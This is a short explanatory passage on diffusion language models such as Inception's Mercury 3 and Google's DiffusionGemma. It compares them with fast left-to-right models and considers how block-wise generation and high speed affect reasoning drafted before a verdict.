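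The strongest diffusion model now appears to be Mercury 3, which the company Inception released in October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests. Both are fast, inexpensive models rather than their makers' best, so diffusion has caught up with lighter left-to-right models but not clearly with the strongest.

Developers of diffusion models still have them reason before answering. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an open model that Google made by retraining Gemma 4. It refines text in blocks of 256 tokens and keeps Gemma's thinking mode. If it finishes one block before starting the next, a verdict in the first block can draw on the rest of that block but not on reasoning in later blocks, so a long problem would still require a draft before the verdict.

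The speed of these models may help more with early verdicts than their ability to write out of order does. Mercury 3 produces 1,068 tokens per second, so it could write a hidden draft of 2,000 tokens in less than two seconds.
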